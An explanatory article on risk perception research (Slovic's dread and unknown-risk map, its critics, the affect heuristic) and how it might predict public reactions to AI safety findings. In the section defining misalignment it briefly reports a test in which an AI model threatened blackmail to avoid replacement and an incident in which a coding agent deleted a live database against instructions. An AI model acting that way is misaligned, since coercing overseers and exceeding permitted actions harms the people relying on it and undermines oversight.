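# Explaining public reactions to AI safety findings with risk perception psychology

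## What is the psychometric approach to risk, and what counts as an AI safety finding?

Risk perception research is the psychological study of how people judge the dangers of activities and technologies. It took shape in the 1970s, during disputes over nuclear power that engineers' estimates of the danger did little to settle. In its main method, the psychometric approach, researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many characteristics, then look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. AI companies and outside researchers now publish reports of systems that deceive, resist instructions or act outside their authority, and people have to judge this kind of danger too. Risk perception research began with hazards such as reactors, pesticides and motorcycles, and whether it can explain how the public and policymakers react to these reports depends first on what it measured.

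The psychometric approach tries to explain why experts and lay people rank dangers differently. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) compared how four groups judged the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Three were lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation), students, and members of a service organisation called the Active Club. The fourth was made up of experts. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. The Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts much lower, but the experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than any of the lay groups did.

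The three psychologists found estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed those estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlations for the lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean deaths per year, while the lay people seem to have considered other things as well.

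Fear of a disastrous year was part of the explanation. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and more than 25 percent expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an American government assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, and that the odds against it in a given year, with 100 reactors running, were about two million to one. No accident record could confirm or refute a figure like that. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out elsewhere that even when statistics are plentiful, someone still has to interpret them and decide how they bear on policy. Fear of disaster accounts for much or all of the gap over nuclear power, but it plays only a small role in most of the 30 activities.

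### Starr and the accident record

An earlier approach tried to determine which risks people will accept without asking them. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr reasoned that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths through trial, error and correction. If so, an analyst can infer the public's preferences from the accident statistics of long-established technologies. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences.

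Starr estimated the monetary benefit of various activities and plotted it against their death rates. He separated voluntary activities, which people choose, from involuntary ones, in which others largely decide how much risk people run. The two kinds fell along separate curves, and the gap between them led to his best-known observation, that the public seems willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also suggested that the risk people accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make eight times the risk acceptable, and that people use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

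Starr's results did not hold up when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed them in *Revealed Preferences*. They fitted curves to Starr's own data points and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities instead of 3. The involuntary curve rested on four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's place on the graph was arbitrary. Without it, the remaining three points gave roughly a sixth power. The two refitted curves crossed, so the ratio between them was not constant, at 1,000 or any other value. Starr had also valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would vanish without it, but Otway and Cohen showed that the output of the utilities sector suggested $100 at most.

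Otway and Cohen's more basic objection was that people accept or refuse a risk according to how large they think it is, while accident records show only how large it actually was. The records also reflect decisions that people made with poor information, in a society that has since changed. Otway and Cohen did keep one part of Starr's idea. They thought it likely that personal control over the outcome and the chance to avoid exposure altogether matter a good deal to whether people accept a risk, but they saw no way to derive a multiplier from the data.

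### Thirty hazards and nine scales

The alternative was to ask people directly. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, including Slovic and Lichtenstein, had 76 people judge a list of 30 activities and technologies. The participants were League of Women Voters members in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study in *What makes risk acceptable?* with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They copied the list exactly and kept the wording as close to the original as an online form allowed, so their paper also serves as a guide to the original procedure.

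The list of 30 items mixes technologies (nuclear power, pesticides, X-rays, food colouring, home appliances) with jobs and pastimes (police work, fire fighting, hunting, skiing, mountain climbing). Some participants judged only the benefits to society and others only the risks. The risk group considered the chance of dying from each item. They ranked the items, gave the least risky a 10, and scaled the rest from there, so that an item twice as risky got a 20. The benefit group used the same method, considering jobs, money, enjoyment and health.

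Next, all participants judged whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. The instructions defined an unacceptably high risk as one that called for serious action, such as legislation. They also described the task as "difficult, if not impossible."

In 1978, half of these judgements were "should be safer". An item's perceived risk was almost unrelated to its perceived benefit, but the level of risk that people said they would accept rose with benefit, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.31 in the two halves of the sample. This is a weak form of the relationship Starr had looked for in the mortality tables.

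The study became famous for its last task, in which participants rated each of the 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics. The averages below, for four of those items, come from Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat of the study.

| Characteristic (1 → 7) | Bicycles | Food preservatives | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary → involuntary | 1.82 | 3.99 | 2.88 | 5.08 |
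| Immediate → delayed harm | 3.14 | 5.51 | 2.36 | 4.39 |
| Known precisely → not known to those exposed | 2.22 | 4.73 | 2.63 | 3.59 |
| Known precisely → not known to science | 2.29 | 3.19 | 2.10 | 2.47 |
| Uncontrollable → controllable | 5.42 | 4.00 | 2.68 | 2.19 |
| New → old | 6.42 | 4.34 | 5.47 | 3.73 |
| Kills one at a time → kills many at once | 2.33 | 2.86 | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| Can think about calmly → great dread | 1.61 | 2.44 | 4.49 | 5.28 |
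| Mishap certain not to be fatal → certain to be fatal | 3.42 | 3.04 | 5.57 | 5.71 |

Hazards differ in their pattern of ratings as well as in how high those ratings are. People rate nuclear power and aviation similarly on catastrophe, control and fatality, but differently on newness and on whether the risk is chosen. They see food preservatives as fairly harmless, but think that those who eat them know little about the risk.

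### How factor analysis turns ratings into a map

Nine numbers for each of 30 hazards are too many to take in at once, and several of the nine overlap. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding how many separate things a set of overlapping measures reflects.

The analysis starts from the correlations between the scales. In the 2013 data, hazards that people rated as newer also tended to be ones whose risks they thought were unknown to those exposed (an absolute correlation of 0.86). Hazards that people dreaded more tended to be ones where they thought a mishap would probably be fatal (0.75) and those exposed had little control (0.70). Dread and newness were barely correlated (0.19, too small to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards). The scales therefore form two groups, and a hazard's ratings in one group do not predict its ratings in the other.

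The calculation first finds the weighted combination of the nine scales that accounts for as much of the variation among the hazards as possible. This is the first factor. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation, and continues until further factors add little. Each scale has a loading on each factor, which is its correlation with that factor. In 1978, newness had a loading of −0.87 on the first factor. Squaring that gives 0.76, so the factor accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the newness ratings. Each hazard also gets a score on each factor, and two scores are enough to place it on a flat map.

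Fischhoff and colleagues found that two factors accounted for about 80 percent of the variation across the nine scales, 59 percent for the first and 21 percent for the second. Fox-Glassman and Weber found 47 and 37 percent. Researchers name the factors after looking at which scales load on each. The 1978 paper called them "technological risk" and "severity", and later work renamed them unknown risk and dread risk. Unknown risk groups hazards that seem new, unobservable, delayed in their effects or poorly understood by science, and dread risk groups those that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and frightening.

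Controllability has shifted between the two factors. In 1978 it loaded heavily on the first, the one associated with unfamiliar technologies, and only weakly on the second. In the studies that Slovic and colleagues ran in the 1980s, lack of control loaded on the dread factor, and in 2013 its loading there had an absolute value of 0.88, about as high as that of the dread scale itself. Involuntariness shifted similarly, but less completely. Because the factors depend on the sample and the choice of scales, they are summaries of ratings, and dread should not be treated as a fixed quantity in the mind.

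In *Rating the Risks*, experts and lay people gave the 30 hazards much the same ratings on the nine characteristics, and the same two factors appeared in every group. The experts agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, catastrophic and dreaded, but they did not count these qualities as part of its risk, since their risk judgements were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The risk judgements of the students and League members, by contrast, could be predicted closely from their ratings of dread and lethality together with their own guesses at the deaths in a normal and in a disastrous year. Much of the disagreement between experts and lay people was therefore about what "risk" should include, which fatality statistics cannot settle.

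### Slovic's map and the wish for regulation

Most later research uses the version of the map in *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), published in *Science*, which places 81 hazards using 18 characteristics instead of the original nine. Dread increases from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste are far into the upper right corner, both dreaded and unknown. Handguns and car accidents, which are deadly but familiar, are in the lower right. Bicycles and alcohol are in the lower left, where people feel they know the danger and can live with it. The upper left holds things like microwave ovens and food additives, which seemed obscure in the 1980s but not terrible.

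Slovic wanted to help those who promote and regulate technologies anticipate public responses, and he found that the horizontal axis, dread, mattered most. The more people dreaded a hazard, the higher they judged its risk, the more they wanted that risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. This result makes the approach interesting to anyone forecasting a political reaction, but it is a correlation across hazards. The same people supplied the dread ratings and the views on regulation, so a general dislike of a technology could produce both. Later psychologists developed this possibility as the affect heuristic, in which people judge risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling.

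The order of the hazards has been remarkably stable. Between the 1978 and 2013 samples, the rankings by perceived risk correlated at 0.83 and those by benefit at 0.91, even though the samples were 35 years apart and made up of quite different people. Some individual hazards did shift. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978, and by 2013 it was still extreme on dread but had fallen to tenth of 30 on unknown risk. Vaccinations rose on both factors. Fox-Glassman and Weber connect such shifts with regulation, experience and news coverage, but say their samples are too small to test this.

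Two of their other results complicate any forecast. The first is that hazards that scored higher on dread seemed riskier, as expected, but hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed *less* risky, and the two effects were about equally large. Many of the items at the top of their risk ranking, such as handguns, smoking and fire fighting, are dangers that people know very well. The newness scale did go with higher perceived risk after controlling for the other eight scales, so the evidence is mixed, but it does not support the idea that unfamiliarity by itself makes people afraid. Predictions about a new technology are therefore weaker when they rest on novelty than when they rest on dread.

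Their second awkward result concerns regulation. In 1978, people wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75. In 2013, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest hazard, yet on average wanted their level of risk to stay about the same. That average can hide a split, since people who want guns to be much safer and people who would tolerate more risk partly cancel out. The individual figures are also strange enough to warrant caution. On average, the participants who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12 times safer and smoking no safer at all. With 75 participants, the result is not enough to overturn Slovic's finding, but it is a reason not to assume that people want something restricted whenever they find it risky.

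This kind of factor analysis is also limited because it uses the mean rating of each hazard. It describes how a group rates hazards differently from one another, but the same two dimensions may not explain why one person worries about a given hazard and another does not. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averaging probably makes individuals look more consistent than they are.

### Misalignment and the three kinds of report

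None of the 30 original items was a technology that could be said to pursue its own aim. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues something that its developers or users did not intend. A program that lies to its user to get a task marked as complete is misaligned. One that writes convincing letters at a fraudster's request is being misused, and one that adds up a column of figures wrongly has made an ordinary error. An AI safety finding is a published report of misaligned behaviour, either in a controlled test or in an incident during use. The public hears about both, along with warnings, which are not findings.

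In a controlled test, researchers build a situation, often one designed to elicit bad behaviour, and record what the AI system does. In May 2025, for instance, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant in a fictional firm, had often threatened to expose an engineer's affair when given information that the engineer was about to replace it. The behaviour in such a test is real, but because the situation is invented, nobody is harmed and the rate of the behaviour is a poor guide to its rate in ordinary use.

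An incident is misaligned behaviour that affects people or systems outside a test. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes. In such cases the damage is real, but the cause is often open to argument because an outsider may not be able to tell whether the system disregarded its instructions or made a mistake. Behaviour that begins in a test can also become an incident, for example if the model being tested reached a real company's server and altered it.

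A warning is a statement by an executive or researcher about what AI systems may do in future. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A warning may cite findings, but it does not itself report how a system behaved, and how much people believe it depends heavily on what they think of the speaker. Warnings also tend to describe far larger harms than any test or incident has produced. If a survey asks about "the dangers of AI" after a month when all three kinds of report were in the news, researchers cannot tell from the answers which kind people were responding to.

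Participants in the classic studies rated whole technologies by their risk of death. An AI safety finding is news about a technology, and most findings so far have involved no deaths, so the studies do not apply to findings directly. The theory applies only if people take the news as a sign of something larger, which researchers call an event's signal value.

The word "control" is also ambiguous. On the original scale, participants judged whether a person exposed to a hazard could avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". A cyclist has this kind of control, but an airline passenger doesn't. When AI researchers speak of losing control, they mean that a system's developers or operators can no longer correct it or shut it down. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is uncontrollable may mean either thing, but a report of misalignment is evidence only about the second kind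 of control.

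## How dreaded and how unfamiliar does AI seem to people?

Few researchers seem to have asked people to rate AI on the classic psychometric scales. The existing ratings put AI in a less extreme place on Slovic's map than researchers who apply the psychometric approach sometimes assume. They place it near the upper right corner, with reactor accidents and radioactive waste. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of American survey data, assumes that AI is high in novelty and low in perceived control.

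### Generative AI among seven digital hazards

The most direct recent measurement comes from *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, the researchers asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to judge seven digital hazards. One was generative AI, which the questionnaire defined as AI that creates original text, images or video, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Participants rated each hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated the hazard on nine scales very close to those used in 1978. The researchers averaged five of these scales into a dread score and the other four into a score for unknown risk.

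| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Participants found generative AI by far the least familiar of the seven hazards. It ranked fourth on dread, and they rated only ordinary browsing as less risky overall. They also disagreed more about AI's overall risk than about any other hazard's.

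Carbone and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how they rated the hazards. At one extreme, a group made up mostly of IT workers (78 percent) dreaded most of the hazards but felt it understood them. At the other, a group scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. The groups overlap a good deal, so they are better read as tendencies than as types of people. All four rated generative AI the most unknown of the seven hazards, which suggests that knowing a lot about computer security does not make AI's risks feel familiar.

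The paper describes generative AI as high on both dimensions, but 4.39 is only slightly above the middle of a seven-point scale. Fox-Glassman and Weber's ratings of older hazards allow a rough comparison. Averaging the corresponding scales in the same way gives nuclear power about 5.6 on dread and 3.7 on unknown risk, commercial aviation 4.9 and 2.4, and food preservatives 3.3 and 4.3. Generative AI therefore falls between preservatives and aviation on dread, well below nuclear power, and slightly above preservatives on unknown risk.

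This comparison spans two countries and 12 years, and one of the dread scales differs. The Americans judged whether a hazard kills people one at a time or many at once, while the Italians judged whether few or many people are exposed to it. A widely used product will score high on exposure even if nobody finds it frightening, so the Italian dread score may overstate how much people dread AI.

Participants who rated generative AI as more unknown saw it as about as risky overall as other participants did (a correlation of −0.05), while those who dreaded it more saw it as riskier (0.47). Across the averages for the seven hazards, the less familiar ones tended to seem less risky, although seven data points are very few. Both results fit Fox-Glassman and Weber's finding that hazards high on the unknown factor did not seem more dangerous.

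*Between AI fear and digital agency*, an online survey experiment with 1,800 people, seems to contradict this. It found that people unfamiliar with generative AI were more afraid of what it might do to public knowledge, for instance by making synthetic content hard to tell from real content. But the two studies measured different things, because the classic scales concern the risk itself, not the rater's experience of the technology. Someone can use ChatGPT every day and still believe that nobody understands its long-term effects. As more people use AI, they should become more familiar with it, but they may still feel that science does not understand the risk.

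### One hazard or many?

A single score for "AI" may also combine things that people judge very differently. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* (Michel and Siegrist, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland about 17 tasks that an AI system could perform. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how high they thought the risks of each task would be if errors occurred. The average ratings ranged from 25 for composing a song to 72 for making a medical diagnosis. Choosing a medical treatment, driving a car and delivering a court judgment each averaged about 71.

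Participants also rated how far each task should be done by a human or an AI system, from 0 (only a human) to 100 (only AI). Searching for information scored 67, programming software 62 and delivering a court judgment 22. Almost a quarter wanted no AI in court judgments and 21 percent wanted none in driving, but only 2 percent wanted none in searching for information.

Perceived risk explains only part of this pattern. Writing a novel and composing a song had the lowest risk ratings on the list, yet people wanted humans to do most of the work. They were more willing to involve AI in planning a financial investment, which they considered much riskier. People can therefore object to using AI for a task without thinking it dangerous, so a survey that records opposition to AI does not necessarily measure dread.

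Earlier researchers had also measured reactions to different aspects of AI separately. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) measures how threatening people find AI by function, such as recognising things, making recommendations or taking decisions, and by area of use. A typical item concerns applications that recommend a medical treatment. A German study, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), went further and used 71 separate statements about AI.

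These studies do not place their items on the dread and unknown dimensions, and neither does much other work on fear of AI. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* (Park, Kim and Moon, 2025) draws on Slovic's approach, but its survey of 2,000 South Koreans measured perceived risk, benefit, trust, knowledge and image. *Who Fears Generative Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) developed a questionnaire from focus groups and tested it with 303 people. The questionnaire covers fears such as job loss and social inequality, but all its items concern generative AI, so it cannot show whether people fear AI more than pesticides or phishing.

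The Italian questionnaire described generative AI as something that produces content. The Swiss list includes driving, in which a machine acts in the world, but no AI agent that works on its own inside a company's computer systems, like the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database. If people judge a system by what it does and how much harm its errors could cause, a chatbot's moderate dread score may not predict well how they would judge such an agent.

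### How well ratings predict perceived risk

AI's place on the map is useful for forecasting only if a hazard's ratings on the nine characteristics predict how risky people think it is. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) tested this with their Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, compared with the original 30. The list includes vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. They started with 10,351 nouns and verbs, and human judges picked out those that could count as risks, with help from software that compared each word with hazards from earlier studies.

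Two online samples of native English speakers then rated the items. In one, 1,506 people each rated 100 of the items from −100 (safe) to 100 (risky). In the other, 2,360 people each rated 20 items from 1 to 7 on the nine classic characteristics. The article doesn't report separate scores for artificial intelligence, but they are in the accompanying data set. Those scores are also out of date, because Hussain and colleagues finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched.

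To measure how well the characteristics predict risk ratings, the researchers fitted a statistical model to part of the list and used it to predict the average ratings of the rest. They also tried to predict the ratings from language alone, using embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers. A program works out these numbers from the words that tend to appear near it in billions of words of text. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so a model fitted to the risk ratings of "war" and "murder" can estimate the rating of "attack".

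One of their embeddings came from people's free associations instead of text. More than 90,000 volunteers had read cue words and given the first words that came to mind. The percentages below are the share of variance in the average risk ratings that each model could predict.

| What the prediction uses | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The nine characteristics | 81.8% |
| Free associations | 74.9% |
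| GloVe (text) | 71.9% |
| Word2Vec (text) | 71.8% |
| BERT (text) | 67.7% |
| GloVe and free associations | 79.4% |
| The nine characteristics and free associations | 91.0% |

The nine characteristics, which psychologists chose in the 1970s, did better than any embedding alone. Combining text and free associations worked about as well as the characteristics, and didn't require anyone to rate hazards for dread. BERT, a 2018 model with the same basic architecture as today's chatbots, did worst. It is designed to use context, and most of the items were single words. All these embeddings are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current language models could do.

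Free associations improved the prediction because they add information that the nine scales miss. Hussain and colleagues compared the classic model's errors with other measurements of the same words, such as how pleasant, concrete and common they are. The scales had captured much of the emotional tone but almost nothing about how common and familiar the words are. Adding the embeddings recovered a large part of both.

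Dread and unknown risk, the two dimensions of Slovic's map, were also harder to separate with a thousand risks than with 30. Two components accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in the nine characteristics, as in the older studies, but most of this came from the first. The second explained only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first component included dread and fatality and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. Some of the scales that should have defined unknown risk, such as newness, were related to the first component at least as strongly as to the second.

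*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the scales to public health risks and found the familiar dread and unknown factors, but for half of the risks, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. Carbone and colleagues included both of these in their dread score. If they are also separate from dread for AI, people could come to see AI as less controllable without finding it more frightening, and a combined score would make that difference hard to see.

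Hussain and colleagues also tried their method on about 15,000 BBC headlines, estimating how risky each word in a headline would seem and averaging the results. Fewer than 1 percent of the headlines contained a hazard from the 1978 study, so that list would have been of little use here. But averaging the scores of individual words ignores what the headline as a whole means. Headlines about a chatbot threatening blackmail and a chatbot preventing it would probably both get high scores because both contain the word "blackmail".

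### Averages and individuals

The figure of 81.8 percent describes averages, each combining the answers of dozens of people. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002) argued that this averaging is why the psychometric approach looks so powerful. Averaging removes errors and individual differences, so even a simple model fits the remaining data well. With individual ratings, he wrote, the approach explains about 20 percent of the variance instead of 60 percent or more. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for inferring how individuals think from the pattern of group averages.

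An invented example shows how this happens. Three people rate four risks from 1 to 7. The first number in each cell is how much the person dreads the risk, and the second is how risky they think it is.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladders | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Pesticides | 5, 4 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Aircraft | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Reactors | 5, 3 | 7, 6 | 3, 6 | 5, 5 |

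The average ratings of dread and risk have a correlation of 1, so dread seems to explain all the variation in risk. Across the 12 individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.38, and dread explains 14 percent of the variance. The correlation is higher for the averages because differences between raters cancel out. For example, Rater C dreads flying much more than Rater A does, but both rate its risk as 3, while Rater B, who is between them on dread, rates it as 6.

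The Italian data show the same contrast. Across the average scores of the seven hazards, dread and overall risk correlate at about 0.75, so dread accounts for 56 percent of the variance. When Carbone and colleagues compared the 300 participants on one hazard at a time, the correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.47, or 7 to 22 percent of the variance, with the highest for generative AI. Dread is therefore a better guide to who worries about AI than to who worries about phishing or malware, but most of the difference between people must come from something else.

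Defenders of the approach reply that critics have usually changed two things at once. The classic studies averaged people's ratings and compared hazards, while most studies of individual ratings compared people. A study can use individual ratings and still compare hazards. In the invented table, the correlation between dread and risk across the four hazards is 0.80 for Rater A, 0.59 for Rater B and −0.19 for Rater C. But for any single hazard, the correlation across the three raters is zero.

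In a study in Santiago, Chile, Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007) tested the two changes separately, as they report in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*. The characteristics explained less when the researchers stopped averaging, as Sjöberg had said, but also when they compared people instead of hazards. The two effects were about the same size, so averaging explains only part of the gap between 60 percent and 20 percent.

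Other results also suggest that the classic characteristics matter to individuals. Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, analysed the answers of 131 residents of Norwich, England, both as averages and person by person. People rated the same hazard differently. At the individual level, some of the strong correlations among the characteristics disappeared, but most of the links between the characteristics and perceived risk remained. The link between perceived risk and whether those exposed know about the risk was more complicated, which is another reason to be careful with predictions based on AI's unfamiliarity. *Participant-focused analysis* also concluded that the classic factors explain individual judgements better than researchers had thought.

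How much the criticism matters depends on what is being forecast. Averages are the right data for comparing hazards, such as predicting whether the public will find a deceptive AI agent more alarming than a phishing campaign. The dread score will not be much help in predicting which voters will change their minds after reading about the agent, because that requires comparing people.

Distinguishing between hazards and people does not resolve Sjöberg's other objections. One is that ratings depend on whose risk people have in mind. In a representative 1999 survey in Sweden, respondents saw the risks of information technology mainly as risks to others, apparently because they thought they could protect themselves. The Italian workers also considered themselves, on average, less at risk from cybersecurity threats than other people of the same age and expertise.

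Sjöberg found that people seem to rate the risk to others when a questionnaire does not specify whose risk it means. But for technologies over which people feel they have little control, their rating of the risk to themselves better predicts whether they want the authorities to act. Respondents could therefore rate the risks of AI highly on average but want little regulation, if most of them are thinking of the risk to other people.

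In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg added that the approach's many replications are weak evidence for it, since almost all of them used the same misleading method. He also argued that novelty has little effect on perceived risk, and the Italian ratings of generative AI support this claim.

Sjöberg's most serious objection was that he thought it more likely that people dread a hazard because they already think it is risky. Researchers usually assume the reverse, that dread makes people see a hazard as risky. If Sjöberg is right, a high correlation between dread and perceived risk would be unsurprising and would explain very little. More ratings of the same kind cannot settle this, whether researchers average them or not. Settling it would take an experiment that changes how much people dread AI and then measures whether their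 judgement of its risk changes too.

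## Do people who see more risk in AI see less benefit?

Psychologists have run an experiment close to the one needed to address Sjöberg's objection, but with older technologies instead of AI. They told people only about a technology's risks or only about its benefits, then measured whether judgements of both risk and benefit changed. They wanted to explain the inverse relationship, which is people's tendency to see less benefit in things they consider riskier.

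This is odd because risk and benefit are separate properties. Heart surgery is dangerous and useful, while a vaccine can be safe and useful. If anything, the two should rise together, because people rarely keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. In a set of four technologies, one for each combination of high or low risk and high or low benefit, risk and benefit are uncorrelated. If society abandons the dangerous and useless one, the correlation among the remaining three is 0.5.

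Perceived risk and benefit were almost unrelated in the 1978 study of 30 hazards, but Alhakami and Slovic (1994) found a negative relationship and linked it to a person's general feeling about the hazard. Finucane and colleagues (2000) developed this into the affect heuristic, in which people use that feeling as a shortcut for judging both risk and benefit. For example, it is much easier to ask oneself how one feels about nuclear power than to work out its risks by recalling accidents, weighing probabilities and comparing other sources of energy. Someone who relies on a bad feeling for both judgments will rate the risk high and the benefit low.

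### Time pressure and one-sided texts

Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments, which Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) describe in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*. In the first, some participants had to judge risks and benefits under time pressure. If people rely on a feeling when they have less time to think, time pressure should strengthen the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and it did. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since random answers would have weakened the relationship. But hurried people may also use other shortcuts, such as treating "risky" and "beneficial" as opposites.

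The second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a text about each, and rated them again. Each text stressed either a high risk, a low risk, a high benefit or a low benefit. The heuristic predicts that a text about risk will also change the judgement of benefit, although it gives no information about benefits, and that a text about benefit will change the judgement of risk.

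Efendic and colleagues repeated this second experiment with the original texts. They registered their plans in advance and recruited 806 Americans and 1,008 Britons online, keeping 776 from each country after exclusions. Each participant read the same kind of text about all three technologies and gave ratings from 1 to 10. For example, people given the low-benefit text on natural gas read that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigerator motors.

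| What the text stressed | Predicted change in the other judgement | Average change in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four texts had the predicted effect, and the effects were moderate. After adjustment for participants' first ratings, the judgement a text was about differed by 2.56 points between its high and low versions. The other judgement differed by 1.15 points in the opposite direction.

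The correlations usually quoted for these experiments are much stronger. In the original study, changes in the two judgements had a correlation of −0.74 (95 percent confidence interval −0.92 to −0.30). In the replication, the correlation was −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. But each correlation rests on only 12 points, one for each combination of four texts and three technologies, and each point summarises a group of readers. The correlations therefore measure how consistently the texts worked, not how closely an individual's judgements of risk and benefit are related.

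The low-benefit text was the exception. It persuaded readers that the technologies were less useful but did not make them seem more dangerous. The original data appear to show the same pattern. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may arouse stronger feelings than information about missing benefits, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. The second explanation would mean people were using the realistic reasoning that seems to be missing from the inverse relationship. Either way, bad news about AI's risks should lower its perceived benefits, but news that AI products are disappointing should not make people more afraid of them.

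Neither the original experiment nor the replication showed that feelings caused the effect. The texts changed one judgement and the other changed with it, but readers might have inferred the second from the first. Someone who learns that a technology is more dangerous than they thought could reasonably conclude that society gains less from it after accounting for the harm from accidents. Some people may also understand "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two scales partly measure the same thing.

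Evidence on mood is mixed. In earlier work cited by Efendic and colleagues, photographs of flooded houses raised perceived risk, and a negative mood strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. In their own American sample, the relationship was slightly stronger among people in a pleasant mood. But few of their participants felt bad, and the researchers measured mood without trying to change it. The experiments therefore provide better support for the inverse relationship, including the effect of perceived risk on perceived benefit, than for the affect heuristic as its explanation.

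### Seventy-one statements about AI

The largest test of how perceived risk relates to perceived benefit for AI comes from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, by Philipp Brauner and four colleagues at RWTH Aachen University. They surveyed 1,100 Germans from an online panel, selected to resemble the population in age, gender, education and other respects. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from 71 about what AI will do or be within ten years, such as "improves our health" or "determines warfare". About 230 people rated each statement.

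Respondents rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall, which the researchers call its value. They converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. The statements averaged 12.7 for likelihood, 34.7 for risk, −5.2 for benefit and −19.7 for value. Only 16 of the 71 had a positive value.

Statements that seemed riskier also seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.524. The researchers predicted each statement's average value from its average risk and benefit, which together explained 96.4 percent of the variance in value. Risk had a weight of −0.504 and benefit a weight of +0.710. This means that a statement rated 10 points riskier than an equally useful one should score about 5 points lower on value, while a statement rated 10 points more useful than an equally risky one should score about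 7 points higher.

For example, the statement that humans can no longer control AI averaged 57.2 for risk and −23.8 for benefit. Multiplying these by the weights and adding the results gives −45.7, close to the actual value rating of −45.8. The fit is worse for the statement that criminals misuse AI, where the same calculation gives −54 but the actual rating was −66.

The 96.4 percent refers to variance across statements, not people. It is also less impressive than it looks, because people answered all the questions about a statement together, and "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning. Someone who calls a development useful and safe has already given most of the reasons for calling it positive. The average ratings for "useful" and "positive" had a correlation of 0.904.

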